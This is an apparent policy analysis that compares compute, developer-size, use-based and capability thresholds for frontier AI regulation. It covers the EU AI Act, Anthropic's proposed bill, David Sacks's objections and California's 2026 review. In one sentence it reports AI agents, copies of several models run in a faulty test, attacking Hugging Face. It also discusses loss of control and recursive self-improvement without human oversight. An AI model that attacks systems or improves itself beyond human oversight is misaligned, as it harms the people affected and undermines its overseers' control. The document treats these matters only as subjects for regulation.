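Designation is useful for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which is well below the threshold. The Commission could have cited its test scores and its users. Designation is much less useful for Evo 2, the DNA model. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and a model that produces only DNA probably isn't one. The law firm Cravath points out that training ordinary models on images and audio as well as text can take more calculations, so a compute threshold doesn't treat all kinds of models alike.

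The weakness of designation is that somebody has to notice the model first. A provider whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP has no duty to notify the Commission that it might qualify. The Act creates a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to such a model, which helps if outsiders can test it. A provider must wait at least six months after designation to ask for a reassessment, and needs new reasons.

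### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes a larger change, which is to base the main duties on the characteristics of the company rather than those of any particular model. A company might qualify by spending more than a set amount, such as $1 billion, on AI research and development each year. Its duties would cover how it conducts its business, including its security and its internal use of models.

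Much of the evidence in earlier sections favors this approach. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic is clearly a frontier company. A research budget also doesn't become misleading when developers move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. And some dangers don't come from any single model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of several models that one company ran in the same faulty test.

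A regulator would still have to measure the budget. Public companies report their research spending, but a large technology company may not report AI spending separately, and it would have some freedom to decide which engineers count as AI researchers. This ambiguity hardly matters for the handful of companies that spend many billions on AI.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* finds generic developer thresholds undesirable because small entities can develop hugely influential and potentially risky models, and it cites DeepSeek as proof. A threshold for AI research spending avoids the worst faults of a headcount threshold, but it does not solve this problem.

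The objection also grows stronger over time. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at $70 million. At a halving time of 8 months, another developer could match that run for about $7 million some 27 months later, even if chips got no cheaper. A company can spend $7 million on a training run with a research budget far below $1 billion.

Defenders of developer-based rules can reply, as defenders of compute thresholds do, that the biggest companies will usually reach a new danger first. This reply has the same limits in both cases.

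### The American dispute over 10^25

The debate over where to set the threshold for regulation became national in 2026. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wants governments to regulate frontier models much as aviation authorities regulate airplanes, with mandatory testing and the power to block or reverse a release. Because these duties would be heavier, it would matter more whom they cover.

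Anthropic published a legislative proposal at the same time. It applies to developers of models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. In October, the news site Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on November 30 he argued that the leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOPs, about a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that rich laboratories could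 absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals.

The compute threshold alone does cover startups. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Sacks claimed a hundredfold gap between the threshold and the frontier, but four days later McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had advanced the frontier with models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold.

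### Does the size test protect startups?

The reply to Sacks is that compute is only half of the test, as the June proposal shows. Anthropic (2026) would cover only large developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer counts as large if it earns more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure rises with inflation.

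Some invented companies show how this differs from SB 53:

| Developer | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Startup: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $30 million in revenue, $60 million on research | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bigger startup: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $100 million in revenue, $600 million on research | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| Laboratory without products: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $2 billion on research | Lighter duties | Covered |
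| Leading laboratory: 6 × 10^25 FLOP, $5 billion in revenue, $5 billion on research | Not covered | Covered |
| Software company: 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, $600 million in revenue, $200 million on research | Not covered | Covered |

The proposal would impose no duties on ordinary startups. It would also impose none on the bigger startup, which trained a model well above 10^26, so it is more lenient toward that company than California is. The research test closes a gap in SB 53 by covering a rich laboratory that sells nothing, but only if the laboratory spends more than $1 billion a year.

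Sacks has a better case about the software company in the last row, which no one considers a frontier developer. He also has a point when he says "eventually". A startup with $30 million in AI revenue that doubles its sales every year passes $500 million in about four years, and the threshold rises only with inflation. But by then it is a large business. If compliance cost $5 million a year (a guess), that would be a sixth of the company's revenue at $30 million but 1% at $500 million.

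The proposal's wording leaves unclear what counts as AI-derived revenue and who "develops" a model, and both affect how many companies it would cover. For example, it is unclear whether revenue counts when a company uses AI to rank advertisements but doesn't sell any AI. For the second question, suppose a software company with $600 million in AI revenue downloads a model that another company trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it for accountants. If its product counts as a model requiring more than 10^25 FLOP, the proposal would cover many successful companies that have never run a large training job, which would make Sacks's warning much more plausible. A legislator could resolve this second question by adding a sentence that counts only the compute a developer uses itself.

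Sacks was also attacking the October bill, not the June proposal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the bill as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". The size test therefore probably carried over into the bill, but the quote doesn't establish the bill's exact wording. EconoTimes' account of Sacks's November remarks doesn't mention a size test.

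A lower compute threshold would not by itself fix the problem that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Anthropic's proposal would clearly improve on SB 53 by making the theft of a model's parameters reportable even if nobody is hurt. But a loss of control would still be reportable only if it caused death or bodily injury. Cimino told critics that the bill's harm thresholds came straight from California law. He accepts that it is probably time to reconsider them, and Mowshowitz thinks they are too high.

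### Who can change a threshold, and how fast

Sacks would presumably raise the threshold as the leaders' training runs grow, while Anthropic would lower it as algorithms improve. An official with the power to update the threshold needs to know the law's goal, which is a good reason to include a clause stating the law's purpose, as LawAI suggests. LawAI also recommends periodic reviews by a designated body with the necessary information and expertise.

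Existing rules and proposals give this power to different people. The waiting times below show how long a change takes once the responsible body has decided on it or recommended it, and the last column shows how far the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall meanwhile, with a halving time of 8 months:

| Rule | Who can change the threshold | Waiting time | Fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
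| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | 3 to 6 months | 23% to 40% |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, after a yearly recommendation | About 12 months | 65% |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | The Secretary of Commerce | None fixed | – |

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure and add benchmarks and other indicators through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend this by another three. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly recommends that officials be able to replace a measure as well as adjust its value.

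California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. The legislature would then have to pass a bill, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 takes effect at the start of 2028. SB 1047 would have been quicker because it would have let a state agency set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027.

The executive order was the most flexible of these rules because its threshold was provisional and the Secretary of Commerce could replace it without consulting Congress. But the next president revoked the whole order just as easily. A legislature that has to vote on every change is slow partly because its decisions are harder to undo, and companies planning a training run a year ahead have some right to know which rules will apply.

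Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year and suggests adding a capability threshold later if the compute needed for dangerous models falls. It does not say that the agency could change the criteria by itself, and it calls for safeguards against giving officials too much discretion.

The October bill seems to limit that discretion much more. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that it would bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for outside evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, so anyone who wanted stricter rules would have to persuade Congress. Hashim's criticism is about safety standards, not the threshold, but it applies to any part of a law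 that only Congress can change.

### California's new recommendations on scope

California may soon drop thresholds for its most basic AI rules. According to the governor, the state's November 2026 review recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". The governor's announcement mentions no minimum compute or revenue. Companies would undergo independent safety testing and verification during training, development and deployment, and the state could order a model shut down in an emergency.

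Read literally, "all AI companies" includes the vendor of a small hiring classifier. Requiring such a company to have its model independently tested for catastrophic risk would waste money and contradict the principle in the state's 2025 report that duties should be proportionate to risk. The legislature could avoid this by making the baseline requirements very light, or by writing standards that depend on what a model can do. Ziosi treats which companies to cover as one of the main choices California faces in implementing SB 53, so the wording is still unsettled.

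The review also recommends that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successor without human input. An activity inside the company would trigger the cap, and neither a compute total nor a list of high-risk uses would reveal that activity. Kaplan also wants to avoid self-improvement without human oversight. Enforcing a cap would require defining how much human involvement is enough, and companies already use AI for a growing share of their research.

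Testing at every stage requires people who can do it, and California has begun to prepare for this. The governor recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. If those auditors are competent, a capability test could become a practical way to decide which models the stricter duties should apply to.

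### Five cases under five rules

A few concrete systems show what each kind of rule covers:

- **Hiring classifier:** a small vendor's résumé scorer, trained with 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP.
- **Biology model:** a nonprofit's DNA model, trained with 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, like Evo 2.
- **Distilled open model:** a downloadable model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on the answers of a much larger one. Its developer has $200 million in AI revenue and spends $300 million on research.
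- **Capable model under 10^26:** a leading company's public model, trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP.
- **Internal model:** a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP that the same leading company uses only for its own coding and research.

The use-based rule is a list of consequential decisions like Colorado's. The size test is the one in Anthropic's proposal. The capability rule applies to any model that shows a dangerous ability in testing. The developer-based rule covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

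| Case | 10^26 FLOP alone | 10^25 FLOP plus developer size | Use-based | Capability test | Developer-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring classifier | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Biology model | No | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| Distilled open model | No | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| Capable model under 10^26 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Internal model | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps | Yes |

Only the use-based rule covers the hiring classifier. If the leading company sold the classifier, the developer-based rule would cover the company, but the rule's duties concern weapons and loss of control, so they would not help a rejected applicant.

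The result for the biology model depends on who designs the test. A laboratory test of genomes designed by the model might reveal a danger that a general test would miss, but it would be slow and expensive, and someone would first have to decide that the model warranted it. None of the other rules would draw attention to a nonprofit with a modest budget.

The distilled model would come under the capability rule if it had learned a dangerous ability from its teacher and someone tested it before publication, since a test afterwards would come too late. The developer-based rule would cover the same model if the leading company had made it. Anthropic's proposal might too, because a company that has trained one model above 10^25 FLOP is a covered developer. But the proposal doesn't make clear whether the company's smaller models then count as covered. The same file could therefore be regulated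 or unregulated depending on who published it, which is hard to defend if the danger lies in what other people do with it.

All but two of the rules clearly cover the model at 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The table assumes that this model has a dangerous ability. Without that ability, the capability rule would not cover it, but the size-based rules would still apply to its developer.

The internal model exceeds 10^26 FLOP, so a compute rule covers it before any release, as long as the company reports its training honestly. The capability rule works only if the law requires tests before the company's own staff start using the model. California's recommendation to test models at every stage would meet that condition. Anthropic would have developers describe substantially riskier internal models in public reports at least every six months, so a company could use such a model for months before outsiders heard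 of it.

Combining the use-based rule with Anthropic's size test would cover the classifier, the capable model and the internal model. It would still miss the biology model and the distilled model, because their developers are small. A separate and much lower compute threshold for biology models, like the one in the revoked executive order, would help with the first. The distilled model is harder to cover. A legislature could require a capability test before anyone publishes the parameters of a general-purpose model above, say, 10^24 FLOP. That would cover the distilled model, but it would also make many small developers pay to test models that turn out to be harmless, the burden Sacks complained about.
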